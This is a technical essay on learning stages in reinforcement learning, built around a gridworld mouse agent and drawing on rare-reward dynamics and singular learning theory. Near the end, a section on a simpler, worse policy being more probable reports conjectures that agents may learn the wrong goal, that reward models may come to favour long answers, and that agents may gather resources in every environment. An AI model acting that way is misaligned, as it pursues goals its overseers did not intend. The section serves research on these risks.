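Change-point detection is a family of statistical methods that look for times when a series of numbers changes its average level or trend. It does not need a list of behaviours. Applied to regret, it should find the drops into phases 2 and 3 without a distance threshold, although most such methods have a setting that decides how large a change must be. It would miss any change of behaviour that leaves regret the same. For example, the two mirror versions of phase 2c have equal regret by symmetry, so a switch from one to the other might not be detected. When the method does find a change, the researcher still has to draw the arrows to learn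 what happened.

Clustering groups checkpoints with similar policies, so it could find a behaviour like phase 2c unaided. But very different policies can belong to the same phase. When the cheese is diagonally below the mouse, a phase 3 mouse may go down first or sideways first. Two perfect phase 3 agents with opposite preferences differ in 12,100 states. Leaving aside the 120 states with no permitted move, their policies are nearly four times as far apart as phase 1 is from the nearest phase 2b policy. A clustering method that compares raw policies across runs could therefore split phase 3 in two and merge phases 1 and 2. Measuring the distance to a whole region of policies avoids this, because the region includes policies with either preference. Clustering is safer within a single run, or on a summary such as the return from each start state.

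A researcher can use probes, which McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero, to look for stages inside the network instead of in its behaviour. For example, they could train a probe at each checkpoint to predict the cheese's position from the activity of one layer, and note when it first succeeds. This probe would probably succeed too early. The network's input includes a map of the cheese, and even untrained convolutions are likely to preserve much of it, so the probe could work throughout phase 1, while the mouse ignores the cheese. It would be better to probe for something the network has to compute, such as whether the cheese lies on a shortest route to the corner, but the researcher would already need to know about the stages to choose it.

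Another way to find stages is to test how a checkpoint responds to a little more training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) does this with checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model, training each for 500 steps with reinforcement learning on synthetic arithmetic problems. Some runs rewarded correct answers, and others gave random rewards. The paper proves, within its theoretical framework, that random rewards cannot help more than correct ones, which leaves three possibilities for a checkpoint: neither kind of reward helps, only correct rewards help, or both do. OLMo-2 went through these three stages with "relatively distinct transitions", and ordinary supervised training on the same problems gave a similar pattern.

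These stages are harder to identify than the mouse's. Over twelve checkpoints from the middle part of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 percentage points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. Even the largest gain came mainly from four of the eight runs. A researcher could still apply the approach to the mouse by training each phase 2 checkpoint briefly with the cheese placed uniformly at random and recording how soon it reaches phase 3. If later checkpoints got there faster, the network would have been making progress during phase 2 that did not show in its regret or policy. Each checkpoint would need several extra training runs, because a single run could succeed or fail by luck.

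## Why stages occur: rewards the agent rarely reaches

A phase 2 mouse can train for thousands of updates without getting better at reaching cheese to its right. The simplest explanation is that it almost never moves right. REINFORCE learns only from successful episodes, so a skill the agent rarely uses improves very slowly. But each small improvement makes success a little more common, and eventually the skill improves quickly.

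### The smallest case

Take an agent with two actions, one of which always earns a reward of 1 while the other earns nothing. A single weight u sets the probability of the good action, p = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which is what softmax amounts to with two actions. The expected return is p, and training moves u in the direction that raises it:

du/dt = p(1 − p).

The factor p appears because the agent picks the good action, and so learns something, in only a share p of its attempts. A change in u then has to pass through softmax, which is nearly flat when p is close to 0 or 1, and this contributes another p(1 − p):

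dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

The time to get from p to one half is therefore 1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p). In supervised learning, a teacher gives the right action on every attempt, which removes one factor of p and leaves dp/dt = p(1 − p)².

| Starting p | Time to reach 0.5 by reward | Time to reach 0.5 with a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 7.9 |

Without a teacher, a skill that starts ten times rarer takes eight or nine times as long to learn. An agent that starts with a success probability of 0.01 spends 95 time units below 0.1, then needs only 27 to get from 0.1 to 0.9. Its learning curve therefore shows a plateau followed by a jump, even on a linear time axis.

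One rare skill gives one wait and one rise. A staircase needs several skills that take off at different times.

### Skills that share weights

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) showed in *Ray Interference* how such waits can follow one another. They gave an agent several situations, each with its own correct action. The policy's score for an action in a given situation is the sum of a weight used only for that action in that situation and a bias used for that action in every situation. Raising an action's bias therefore makes it more likely in every situation, including those where it is wrong.

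With two situations and two actions, let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of acting correctly in each. Writing a for J₁(1 − J₁) and b for J₂(1 − J₂), the learning dynamics are

dJ₁/dt = 2a² − ab and dJ₂/dt = 2b² − ab.

The first term in each equation is the same as in the smallest case, but doubled because two weights now contribute. The second term is interference. When b is more than twice a, J₁ falls while J₂ rises. Early in training, this happens whenever the agent is more than about twice as good in one situation as in the other.

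Suppose the agent starts at 5% in the first situation and 15% in the second. In a numerical solution of the equations, the second skill passes 90% after about 12 time units. The first skill declines, eventually to 0.7%, before it recovers, and takes roughly 180 units to reach 50%, compared with about 12 if it were learned alone. For most of those 180 units, the agent's total performance barely changes, although nothing prevents it from learning both skills.

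Schaul and colleagues found that half of the simulated runs with this total starting performance hit a plateau flat enough to make learning about ten times slower than necessary. The plateaus disappeared when they gave each situation its own weights. They also disappeared when the researchers made the data independent of performance, either by choosing actions at random or by using supervised learning. Interference alone does not produce plateaus, because it is just as strong in the supervised version.

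With eight situations, a typical run learned about three skills together and then the others one at a time, with plateaus that grew exponentially longer. Schaul and colleagues suggest this is because the last skills have been getting worse for the longest time and must also develop without disturbing everything the agent already knows.

The exact results are for very small problems. Schaul and colleagues suspect that the same process causes plateaus in Atari games, but they point out that plateaus are far from universal in deep reinforcement learning. Sharing weights can help as well as harm, since learning one skill may produce features that are useful for another.

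### Plateaus that come from depth

In the two-situation example, the policies that are perfect in one situation and fail completely in the other are saddle points. A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero although some directions still lead to improvement. The gradient is tiny near a saddle point, so training slows down there. Networks with several layers have saddle points even when they are trained without rewards.

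Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked this out for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Such a network can represent nothing that a single layer couldn't, but it learns differently. For suitable starting weights, its training splits into separate patterns linking inputs to outputs. If s is the strength of a pattern in the data and u is how much of it the network has learned, then

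τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. In a network with one hidden layer, u is the product of a weight into that layer and a weight out of it. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other, so when both are near zero neither moves much. Each pattern therefore follows an S-shaped curve, and the network learns strong patterns before weak ones.

This wait depends much less on the starting point than the wait for a rare reward does. A pattern that starts at a thousandth of its final strength reaches half strength after 3.5 τ/s, and starting a thousand times smaller only doubles that time, to 6.9 τ/s. Schaul and colleagues noticed the resemblance to their own equations but called their explanation of it speculative. In particular, they could not tell whether learning one pattern undoes progress on another. According to earlier work reviewed in *Make Haste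 Slowly* (2025), depth also biases a linear network towards low-rank solutions, which combine only a few independent patterns.

Saddle points of this kind also appear in a model of learning in live mice. Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, trained 40 mice to turn a wheel according to whether a striped pattern appeared on the left or the right of a screen. Thirty reached 70% accuracy, after a median of 19 days. At first the mice ignored the pattern and came to favour one direction. Later, many based their choice on only one side of the screen, turning one way if the pattern appeared there and the other way if it did not. A mouse's early bias predicted which side it would use weeks later.

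A model with one hidden layer reproduced this sequence, slowing down near a series of saddle points that matched the strategies. A version without the hidden layer showed neither the one-sided strategies nor the plateau at the start. Some simulated mice never learned because they stayed close to a saddle point, which may also explain why some live mice failed. The match depends on how Liebana and colleagues wired the model, since a fully connected version did not reproduce the data.

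Rare reward cannot explain the first plateau in this experiment, because guessing earned the mice water half the time from the first day. Depth is a separate possible cause of stages. It could also matter for the gridworld mouse, because its network has many layers. The gridworld mouse sometimes goes through a phase 2c, when it goes straight to the cheese from one side only. This looks rather like the one-sided strategies of the live mice.

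### Long chains of correct choices

Reward also becomes rare when it requires many correct choices in a row. *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) models this with a single-layer network that makes T yes-or-no choices per episode. In the basic version, the network receives a reward only if all T choices are correct. Its choices do not affect its next input, which makes the mathematics tractable. When inputs have very many dimensions, two numbers describe the whole course of learning: the length of the network's weight vector and its alignment with the weights that would make every choice correctly.

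If P is the chance of getting one choice right, the alignment grows at a rate that contains the factor P^(T−1). With T = 12, this factor is 1/2,048 while the network is guessing, and 0.31 once it gets 90% of choices right. This produces a plateau followed by a rapid jump, and the plateau lengthens as T grows. The same network has no such plateau in supervised learning.

Patel and colleagues found that rewarding the network for getting most, rather than all, of the choices right shortened the plateau but lowered the network's final accuracy. They saw the same trade-off in a modified version of the video game Bossfight, where the agent must dodge projectiles. Agents trained with four lives could survive a few mistakes and still earn the reward. Agents trained with one life learned more slowly but eventually overtook them.

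In a maze, each choice affects what comes next, so learning can travel backwards from the goal. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* describes mice searching for water in a branching maze. At least half of them switched abruptly to direct routes. Reddy's *A reinforcement-based mechanism for discontinuous learning* (2022) reproduced these switches, which look like insight, with an agent that only makes small adjustments to the value it assigns to each turn. The agent first learns the last turn before the water, because only that turn leads directly to reward. Once that turn is reliable, the one before it becomes worth learning, and so on. Learning moves steadily back towards the entrance, but long direct runs become common only when it gets there.

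The wave's speed is proportional to r/(r + e^b − 1), where r is the size of the reward and b is the strength of the agent's initial bias against the correct turn. With r = 12, raising b from 2 to 4 cuts the speed by 72%. When Reddy made the agent explore without using what it had learned, the wave lost its sharp front and spread out. The sharpness therefore comes from the feedback between behaviour and learning, as it does in the smallest case. Reddy also reanalysed the records of the live mice and found that longer direct routes appeared later than shorter ones, which is expected if learning spreads as a wave but not if it happens in a single moment of insight.

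Reddy's result does not transfer directly to the cheese-in-the-corner gridworld. The same agent learned smoothly on an open 6 by 6 grid, where many routes are equally good. Branching mazes force the agent to learn along one path, and the cheese-in-the-corner gridworld has no such paths. If stages do occur there, the more likely cause is that the cheese positions favour some moves over others.

### The two waits of the gridworld mouse

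An untrained mouse makes each of the four moves about a quarter of the time. Episodes with the cheese in the corner reward moving up and left, which makes those moves more likely and right and down less likely. All states share the last layer's biases, one per move, as in the example by Schaul and colleagues, and they also share the earlier layers. By phase 1, right and down have become rare even in states where they are correct.

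The mouse then stays in phase 1 because good and bad moves earn almost the same, not because reward is rare. Given enough time, a phase 1 mouse reaches the cheese in every corner episode. For a mouse on the top row, three cells to the right of the cheese, with γ = 0.98, moving left is worth 0.92 and bumping into the wall is worth 0.89. The mouse can learn to prefer moving left only from this small difference.

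This difference can be calculated for each discount factor and compared with the time at which phase 2 begins, using the formula that Elliott and colleagues fitted to their runs. For α = 0.4:

| γ | Advantage of moving left | Updates before phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.052 | 600 |
| 0.98 | 0.036 | 850 |
| 0.99 | 0.019 | 1,600 |

Multiplying the wait by the advantage gives between 30 and 32 in every row, so the wait is almost exactly inversely proportional to the advantage, though the agreement is slightly looser at α = 0.5. We would expect this relationship if the gradient determines the wait, but it is weak evidence for that explanation over others. A smaller advantage also leaves the mouse less regret to remove, so any theory in which regret drives the transition would predict something similar.

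The wait in phase 2 fits the account of rare reward much better. The mouse fails from 71% of uniform starts, where it gets almost no reward and therefore almost no gradient. Suppose that it still moves right or down 1% of the time in places where the phase 2 policy normally would not. The average failed start needs about five such moves, so its chance of success is very roughly one in ten billion. One such move is enough if the cheese is in the next cell to the right or directly below, but this is true of only 1.5% of uniform starts. At α = 0.6, with one episode from each of 9,600 environments, these starts would supply about 87 episodes per update, and about one of those would end in reward.

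Learning should therefore begin with cheese that is very close on the wrong side, then spread to cheese further away. Because the network shares its weights between states, success with nearby cheese may quickly improve the mouse's behaviour when the cheese is further away. A researcher could check the order by computing the exact return from each start state at closely spaced checkpoints during the transition.

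This account might also explain why the mouse enters phase 3 at such different times in different runs. The wait in the smallest case is roughly proportional to 1/p, so it would be about five times as long in a run that suppresses rightward moves to 0.2% as in one that suppresses them to 1%. If this is right, the probability of moving right or down near the start of phase 2 should predict how long that phase lasts.

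The equations above assume that weights change in proportion to their gradients, but Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size. In the smallest case, with little noise, this would remove most of the slowness, because u would rise at a nearly constant speed and the wait would grow only with the logarithm of 1/p. The wait can still be long with Adam if noise from other episodes keeps the typical gradient large. The mouse's training has such noise because up and left are equally good in many states, and REINFORCE without a baseline strengthens whichever move the mouse happened to make. These updates cancel on average but not within a batch.

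### Changing exploration, the baseline or the starting weights

Suppose 10% of the agent's actions are random, an adjustment Schaul and colleagues considered. In the smallest case, the wait drops from 108 to about 42 when starting at p = 0.01, and from 1,013 to about 86 when starting at p = 0.001. For the mouse, random moves should shorten phase 2 considerably and make its length vary less across runs. They should not shorten phase 1, where reward is already common, so comparing the two phases would be a good test of the account.

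This works only if the update treats random moves like any others. A common correction weights each episode by how likely the agent's own policy was to produce it. That makes the average gradient what it would be without random moves, so the factor p returns.

Subtracting a baseline from the return doesn't change the average gradient either, because the baseline is the same for every action in a state and the action probabilities always add up to 1. With plain gradient steps and large batches, the stages should therefore last about as long as they do without one. With Adam, a baseline could shorten them, because a good baseline removes the noise from states where up and left are equally good. Training the mouse with and without a baseline, and with and without Adam, would show how much of each wait comes from noise.

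In the model that Patel and colleagues tested, a penalty for failure shortened the first plateau, but a large penalty could trap the network in a poor solution. A baseline should not be expected to act the same way. Their main equations use a simplified version of REINFORCE in which, unlike in the exact rule, subtracting a constant from every reward changes the average direction of learning. However, they found qualitatively similar learning curves with the exact rule.

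Making all the starting weights smaller should lengthen the waits only modestly if the waits come from depth, as in the networks of Saxe and colleagues. Starting weights that make the mouse choose right and down less often should lengthen phase 2 a great deal. A mouse that starts with weights trained on uniformly placed cheese should skip phase 2, since it has almost no regret left to remove.

A more informative experiment would start from a phase 2 checkpoint and halve the four scores that the network produces in each state. The mouse would still rank its moves in the same order but would be less certain of them. In the two-action case, a move with a probability of 1% would rise to 9%, and the wait would fall from 108 to about 14. If the mouse then reached phase 3 much sooner than an unaltered copy, the rarity of the right moves would explain much of the delay. If it became more certain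 again and stayed in phase 2 for just as long, something else would have to be the cause.

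## Why stages occur: the trade between regret and complexity

Rare rewards explain why one learning rule is slow to leave phase 2. Elliott and colleagues offer an explanation that depends very little on the learning rule. Far more settings of the weights produce a crude policy than a precise one, so a learner with little evidence will probably end up with a crude one. As evidence accumulates, the crude policy's regret lowers its probability further, and eventually the better policy becomes more probable even though fewer settings produce it. The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian learning.

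### Many weights, one policy

The mouse's network has 197,444 weights. Its policy has 43,560 free numbers, three for each state, because the fourth action's probability follows from the other three. So for any weights, there are at least 153,884 independent directions in which a very small step leaves the policy practically unchanged.

Some of these directions are easy to find. Softmax depends only on the differences between the four scores, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change its output. The feedforward layers use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so doubling the input to one ReLU unit and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output.

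Other freedom to change the weights depends on the agent's behaviour. A phase 1 mouse moves the same way wherever the cheese is, so weights that carry information about the cheese can change a good deal as long as later layers don't use that information. In phase 3, the same change could send the mouse the wrong way.

The best settings of a neural network form valleys in the error, which can cross each other and have very flat floors. Statisticians call such models singular. The classical formulas for large samples fail for them because those formulas assume that the best setting is a single point, with the error rising around it like the sides of a bowl.

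### Measuring simplicity by volume

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how much the parameters can change around a solution without raising regret much. Take a parameter setting w* at a local minimum of regret, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose regret is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. A small λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings are almost as good as w*.

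Suppose the regret near the minimum is w², where w is a single weight. The regret stays below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, a range of width 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the regret is w⁴ instead, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, w must stay within 0.01 of its best value in the first case, but only within 0.1 in the second.

| Regret near the minimum | Volume with regret below ε | λ |
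|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| w₁², with w₂ free | proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 |
| w₁² × w₂² | proportional to ε^(1/2), times a logarithm | 1/2 |

In the simplest cases, λ is half the number of directions that the solution constrains. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calculates λ exactly for a small autoencoder that compresses six inputs into two hidden numbers. The weights form a regular pentagon in one solution and a hexagon in another. The hexagon constrains three more directions (two weights and a bias), so λ rises from 7 to 8.5, while the loss falls from 0.069 to 0.048.

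*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes simplicity in this sense as a smaller λ, not fewer parameters. The mouse has 197,444 weights in all three phases, but Elliott and colleagues' LLC estimates average 28 in phase 1, 126 in phase 2 and 329 in phase 3. In theory, multiplying every reward by ten would not change these values, because it changes the height of the valley's sides but not the exponent.

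### A posterior over policies

Bayesian learning starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. For each observation, we multiply the probability of each setting of the weights by the probability of the observation under that setting. Normalising the result gives the posterior.

In reinforcement learning there are rewards but no right answers to predict. Elliott and colleagues bridge the gap with an idea from control theory, that a probability can stand for e to the power of minus a cost. With regret as the cost, n trajectories give the generalized posterior

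p(w | data) ∝ exp(−nβ G_n(w)) φ(w),

where G_n(w) is the regret of policy w as estimated from the data. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly regret counts. With β = 1, a policy with regret 0.37 loses a factor of about 40 to a perfect one after ten trajectories.

A 2016 result by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker supports the exponential form, which is the only one that gives the same answer whether a learner takes in two observations together or one after the other. But the exponential form meets this requirement for every β, so the requirement does not determine the temperature.

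Earlier policies produced most of the data, and each trajectory's regret reflects the policy that produced it. To use a trajectory to judge another policy, Elliott and colleagues multiply its regret by an importance weight, the probability of the trajectory under the policy being judged divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. For example, a phase 1 mouse has a 1/8 chance of moving left three times in a row. A phase 3 mouse with cheese three cells to its left would do it every time, so the trajectory counts eightfold in phase 3's estimate. The environment's probabilities drop out of this ratio, as they do from the REINFORCE update.

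The weighted estimate is right on average but can be badly wrong in practice. Suppose we use data from a phase 1 mouse, which almost never walks right, to evaluate a mouse that always does. Every trajectory in the data gets a weight near zero, so the estimated regret is also near zero, and this useless policy looks almost perfect. The estimate is right on average only because of very rare trajectories with enormous weights, which may not appear in any realistic amount of data.

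For the mouse, Elliott and colleagues get around this by also defining an annealed posterior, which replaces the estimate with the exact regret G(w) and so has no sampling noise or importance weights. Here n is no longer a count, and only the product nβ matters, which sets how heavily the posterior weights regret.

### The free energy formula

When β = 1, the posterior probability of a region U of weight space is proportional to Z, the integral of exp(−nG(w)) φ(w) over U. The free energy of U is F = −log Z, so a region with lower free energy has higher probability.

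A rough argument gives the size of Z. Settings whose regret exceeds the region's minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing. The rest fill a volume of about n^(−λ), by the definition of the LLC, and each contributes about e^(−nG). Hence Z is about e^(−nG) × n^(−λ), and

F ≈ nG + λ log n.

The first term penalises regret and the second penalises complexity. Because n grows much faster than log n, complexity can determine the outcome when n is small, but regret determines it once n is large enough.

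Elliott and colleagues prove that this formula still holds despite the noise in G_n, at least near an optimal policy. They first use a central limit theorem for observations from different sources to show that the estimated regret differs from the true regret by an amount of order 1/√n. They then use Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities to find coordinates in which the regret near a minimum is a product of powers, such as u₁²u₂⁴, however complicated its original form. In these coordinates, the noise shrinks towards the minimum at least as fast as the square root of the regret, so it cannot create false minima. Watanabe had already worked out the remaining integral.

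### A corrected assumption, and a harder one

The step about fading noise relies on the theorem's assumption that no episode earns more than the best policy's average from the same start. The version of the paper dated 10 November 2026 credits Edmund Lau with finding an error in the original formulation of this assumption. Its appendix now measures each trajectory's regret against the best return from that trajectory's start.

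The mouse example shows why the baseline for regret matters. At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, a perfect mouse earns 1 when the cheese is in the next cell and 0.68 when it is in the opposite corner, with an average of 0.86 over all starts. Measured against that average, its regret is −0.14 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, so even perfect play breaks the assumption. Both regrets are zero when measured against the best possible return from each start. The paper's main text defines a trajectory's regret from the average, so the appendix's definition is the one to use. The susceptibilities paper by Elliott and colleagues dates from May 2026, and readers should check any statement of the theorem there against the November appendix.

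Strictly speaking, the mouse's network fails two other requirements of the theorem. The theorem requires smooth activation functions, but ReLU has a kink at zero. It also requires that the network can represent an optimal policy, which softmax prevents. The kink probably matters little. The lack of an optimal policy is more of a problem, because training can always lower the regret slightly by making the scores more extreme.

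The early stages raise a bigger problem. Phases 1 and 2 have regret well above zero, so if they are minima at all, they are local ones. For these the theorem adds a condition called relatively finite variance:

average of (f(w) − f(w₀))² ≤ C × (G(w) − G(w₀)).

Here w₀ is the local minimum, w is any nearby setting, f is the weighted regret of a single trajectory and C is a constant. This means that two policies with nearly equal regret must also have nearly equal weighted regret on each trajectory.

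An ideal phase 2 mouse fails this condition. When the cheese is to its right, it can go up first or left first, and it misses the cheese either way. Two phase 2 policies that favor different routes therefore have equal regret, so the right side is zero. But they assign different probabilities to the failed trajectories, so the left side is positive. Their estimated regrets then differ by chance, by an amount of order 1/√n. Multiplying by n gives a difference of order √n, which eventually outgrows λ log n. In discussing how to relax their assumptions, Elliott and colleagues cite a related case from 2022 in which the free energy gains a larger term.

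The annealed posterior removes both this problem and the noise, but another problem remains because phase 2 is probably not a minimum. If the cheese is in the next cell to the right, any increase in the tiny probability of moving right raises the expected return, so the expected return has a slight slope there. The formula can still serve as an approximation while the slope is too small to matter, but there is no theorem for how long that lasts.

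### The critical number of trajectories

Suppose one region has a simple policy and another a policy with less regret and a higher LLC. Let δG be the regret that the better policy removes and δλ the complexity it adds. The two free energies are equal when n δG = δλ log n, so the critical number n* satisfies

n* / log n* = δλ / δG.

With δλ = 100 and δG = 0.2, the right side is 500 and n* is just under 4,200:

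| n | Regret term, n δG | Complexity term, δλ log n | More probable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 691 | Simple |
| 4,000 | 800 | 829 | Simple |
| 4,400 | 880 | 839 | Better |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 921 | Better |

The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 4,000 trajectories, the odds are more than a trillion to one in favour of the simple policy, and at 4,400 the odds against it are even longer. Elliott and colleagues call this a Bayesian phase transition and use it to model the sudden drops in regret.

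The formula leaves out terms that do not grow with n, and these can be large. For example, a δλ of 100 could come from 200 additional weights that must take precise values. If the regret rose 100 times as steeply around each of them, the better region's free energy would rise by another 460, and n* would increase from 4,200 to about 6,700. Elliott and colleagues also note that a different prior can delay a transition or remove it.

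The mouse's numbers are close to those in the example. The average LLC estimates for phases 1 and 2 differ by 98. At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the earlier calculation of returns gives a regret of about 0.51 for an ideal phase 1 mouse and 0.37 for an ideal phase 2 mouse, so δG is 0.14 and n* is about 6,100. This is fewer than the 9,600 trajectories in a single update. In the actual runs, however, phase 2 begins near update 990, after about 9.5 million trajectories.

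The theory does not fix the scale, so a mismatch by a factor of about 1,600 does not refute it. Raising the reward for the cheese from 1 to 10 would multiply δG by ten and reduce the n* of 4,200 to about 280, but training with Adam would hardly change. Lowering β also rescales the predicted transition times, making them later. If each trajectory counted for 1/1,600 of its nominal value, the theory would predict the first transition at the right time.

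The second transition would then come too early. For phases 2 and 3, δλ is about 203 and δG is 0.37, so the predicted transition comes when nβ reaches about 4,600. But most runs had not reached phase 3 after 48 million trajectories. To match that delay, β, the weight given to each trajectory, would have to be less than 1/10,000, so no single temperature fits the timing of both transitions.

### Does the theory get the order right?

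The order of the crossings is a bigger problem than their wrong dates. The crossing from phase 2 to phase 3, at 4,600, comes before the crossing from phase 1 to phase 2, at 6,100. Phase 2 therefore never has the lowest free energy, and the posterior should jump straight from phase 1 to phase 3.

A lower β moves both crossings by the same factor and cannot reverse them. Phase 2 gets a turn only if

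(regret removed by 1→2) / (regret removed by 2→3) > (LLC added by 1→2) / (LLC added by 2→3).

The estimates put the right side at 98/203, or 0.48. The left side follows from the same exact returns:

| | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| α = 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| α = 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Only one of the twelve settings exceeds 0.48, although phase 2 appeared in ten of them. A test by Elliott and colleagues suggests that this mismatch is not just a result of averaging. To show that the LLC is not just regret in other units, they compared how much it rose per unit of regret removed in the two transitions, using 23 runs with all three phases. The rates differed clearly (p = 0.0001), and the first was higher. But phase 2 should never appear when the first transition has the higher rate.

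Still, the ratio is a very good guide to which settings lead agents to skip phase 2. In the experiment with twelve settings, agents always skipped it at ratios of 0.32 and 0.34, and some skipped it at 0.35. At 0.36, Elliott and colleagues reported skipping only later, in the larger set of runs for the susceptibilities paper, and they report none at 0.37 or above. The inequality therefore seems to have the right form but the wrong threshold. The threshold would be near 0.36 if the true LLC of phase 3 were about 400 instead of 329, and estimates of this LLC may well be that far off. However, the agreement is not unique to this theory, because on almost any account in which regret drives learning, a stage that gains little compared with the next one is the most likely to be skipped.

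### From the posterior to gradient descent

The missing phase could also reflect a real difference between Bayesian learning and training. Posterior probability can shift directly to any region, however far away, but gradient descent moves in small steps, so it might pass through phase 2 because that phase lies on its path.

Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that each sudden transition in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition between the same two regions. They confirmed by sampling that their autoencoder's posterior makes the main jump they had calculated, and found that ordinary training also moves from low to high LLC. This is good evidence that the two kinds of learning can follow the same path, but it comes from a network with fewer than twenty weights and biases.

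Mathematical results cover part of the gap. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists conditions under which stochastic gradient descent samples from a posterior with its own temperature: small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and gradient noise that varies slowly with the weights. The mouse's training differs from this setting because it has no fixed dataset and Adam rescales the steps. The result also describes where training ends up after visiting every region in proportion to its probability, which an agent that spends most of its run in phase 2 has not done.

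*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) makes the difference precise using the order of two limits. The weights settle where the posterior concentrates if training time goes to infinity before the noise goes to zero, but they can stay in a local minimum forever if the noise goes to zero first.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses how gradient descent with small steps and added random noise moves along a valley of equally good solutions. The weights drift towards the more degenerate solutions, and the pull grows without limit as the weights get close to them. This fits the slow fall of the LLC during phase 3, when the policy barely changes, but it does not explain a jump from one valley to another.

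The mouse's training also minimises a slightly different quantity from the one in the theory. Following the gradient of the estimated regret is equivalent to using REINFORCE with the best possible return from each start as the baseline. The mouse trained without a baseline, so its failed episodes did not discourage the moves that led to them.

Researchers can also use the theory without settling any of this. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of the weights at each point in training as a separate small Bayesian model. The LLC then describes the neighbourhood that training has reached, regardless of how it got there.

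### When a simpler, worse policy is more probable

Elliott and colleagues draw a conclusion for AI safety. Theoretical guarantees of safe behaviour, where they exist, usually assume that training comes close to an optimal policy. But the posterior can favour a policy with more regret as long as it is simpler by

δλ > (n / log n) × δG.

On this view, an agent can learn the wrong goal even when optimisation works well, because that goal may be the most probable outcome for the amount of experience it has had.

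The mathematics behind this applies to the generalized posterior in the limit of many trajectories. Comparing an optimal policy with a worse one also requires the variance condition, which phase 2 appears to violate. The extension to real training is by analogy, as Elliott and colleagues acknowledge.

Taken at face value, the inequality also allows only very small gaps in regret. After 10 million trajectories, an LLC advantage of 100 outweighs a regret of only about 0.00016, roughly equivalent to losing the whole reward once in 6,000 episodes. The mouse stays in phase 2 for tens of millions of trajectories with a regret of 0.37, so either each trajectory counts for very little or something else, such as the rarity of reward, keeps it there. The inference is more convincing for faults that show only in rare situations, where a simpler policy loses almost no reward.

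Elliott and colleagues suggest that the same logic applies to reward models that learn to favour long answers, and to agents that gather resources in every environment because one general habit is simpler than many tailored plans. These are conjectures, since they measured the LLC only in the mouse. They predict that the mouse's LLC should rise each time its regret drops, which the account based on rare rewards does not imply.

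## Measuring complexity during training

If stages come from a trade between regret and complexity, the mouse's LLC should rise whenever its regret drops. Nobody can calculate the LLC of a network with 197,444 weights exactly, so Elliott and colleagues estimate it. They disturb the weights of a checkpoint at random and record how much worse the mouse becomes. If w* is the checkpoint, the estimate is

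λ̂ = nβ × (average regret of the disturbed copies − regret of w*).

The copies must come from the generalized posterior around w*, where copies become exponentially rarer as their regret rises. An example with a single weight shows why this gives the LLC. If the regret is w², the posterior is a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ), so the average regret is 1/(2nβ) and the estimate is 1/2, which is the true LLC. If the regret is w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is 1/4, which is again the true value.

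### The sampling procedure

SGLD produces the copies. It resembles training with two additions, random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint:

1. Start at the checkpoint, with w = w*.
2. Play a batch of episodes with the current weights, estimate the gradient of the regret from them, and update the weights: w ← w − (ε/2) × [nβ ∇G(w) + (w − w*)/σ²] + √ε × η. Here ε is the step size and η is a fresh standard normal number for each weight.
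3. Repeat this thousands of times. Ignore the early part of the chain (the burn-in), then record the regret at regular intervals.
4. Average the recorded regrets, subtract the regret of w* and multiply by nβ. Do the same for several independent chains and average the results.

The pull towards w* amounts to a Gaussian prior with variance σ² centred on the checkpoint. It stands in for the sharp boundary that the theory draws around a solution, and its strength, 1/σ², is called the localization. Elliott and colleagues use a preconditioned version of SGLD, which scales each weight's step much as Adam does. Their settings are:

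| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Chains per checkpoint | 5 |
| Steps per chain | 6,000 |
| Levels per step | 4,800 |
| nβ | 1,000 |
| Localization (1/σ²) | 200 |
| Step size (ε) | 0.000001 |

In the susceptibilities paper, Elliott and colleagues record every fourth step and discard the first 500 of the 1,500 draws in each chain. Measuring one checkpoint takes about five GPU-hours, whereas training the whole agent took three hours on a newer card.

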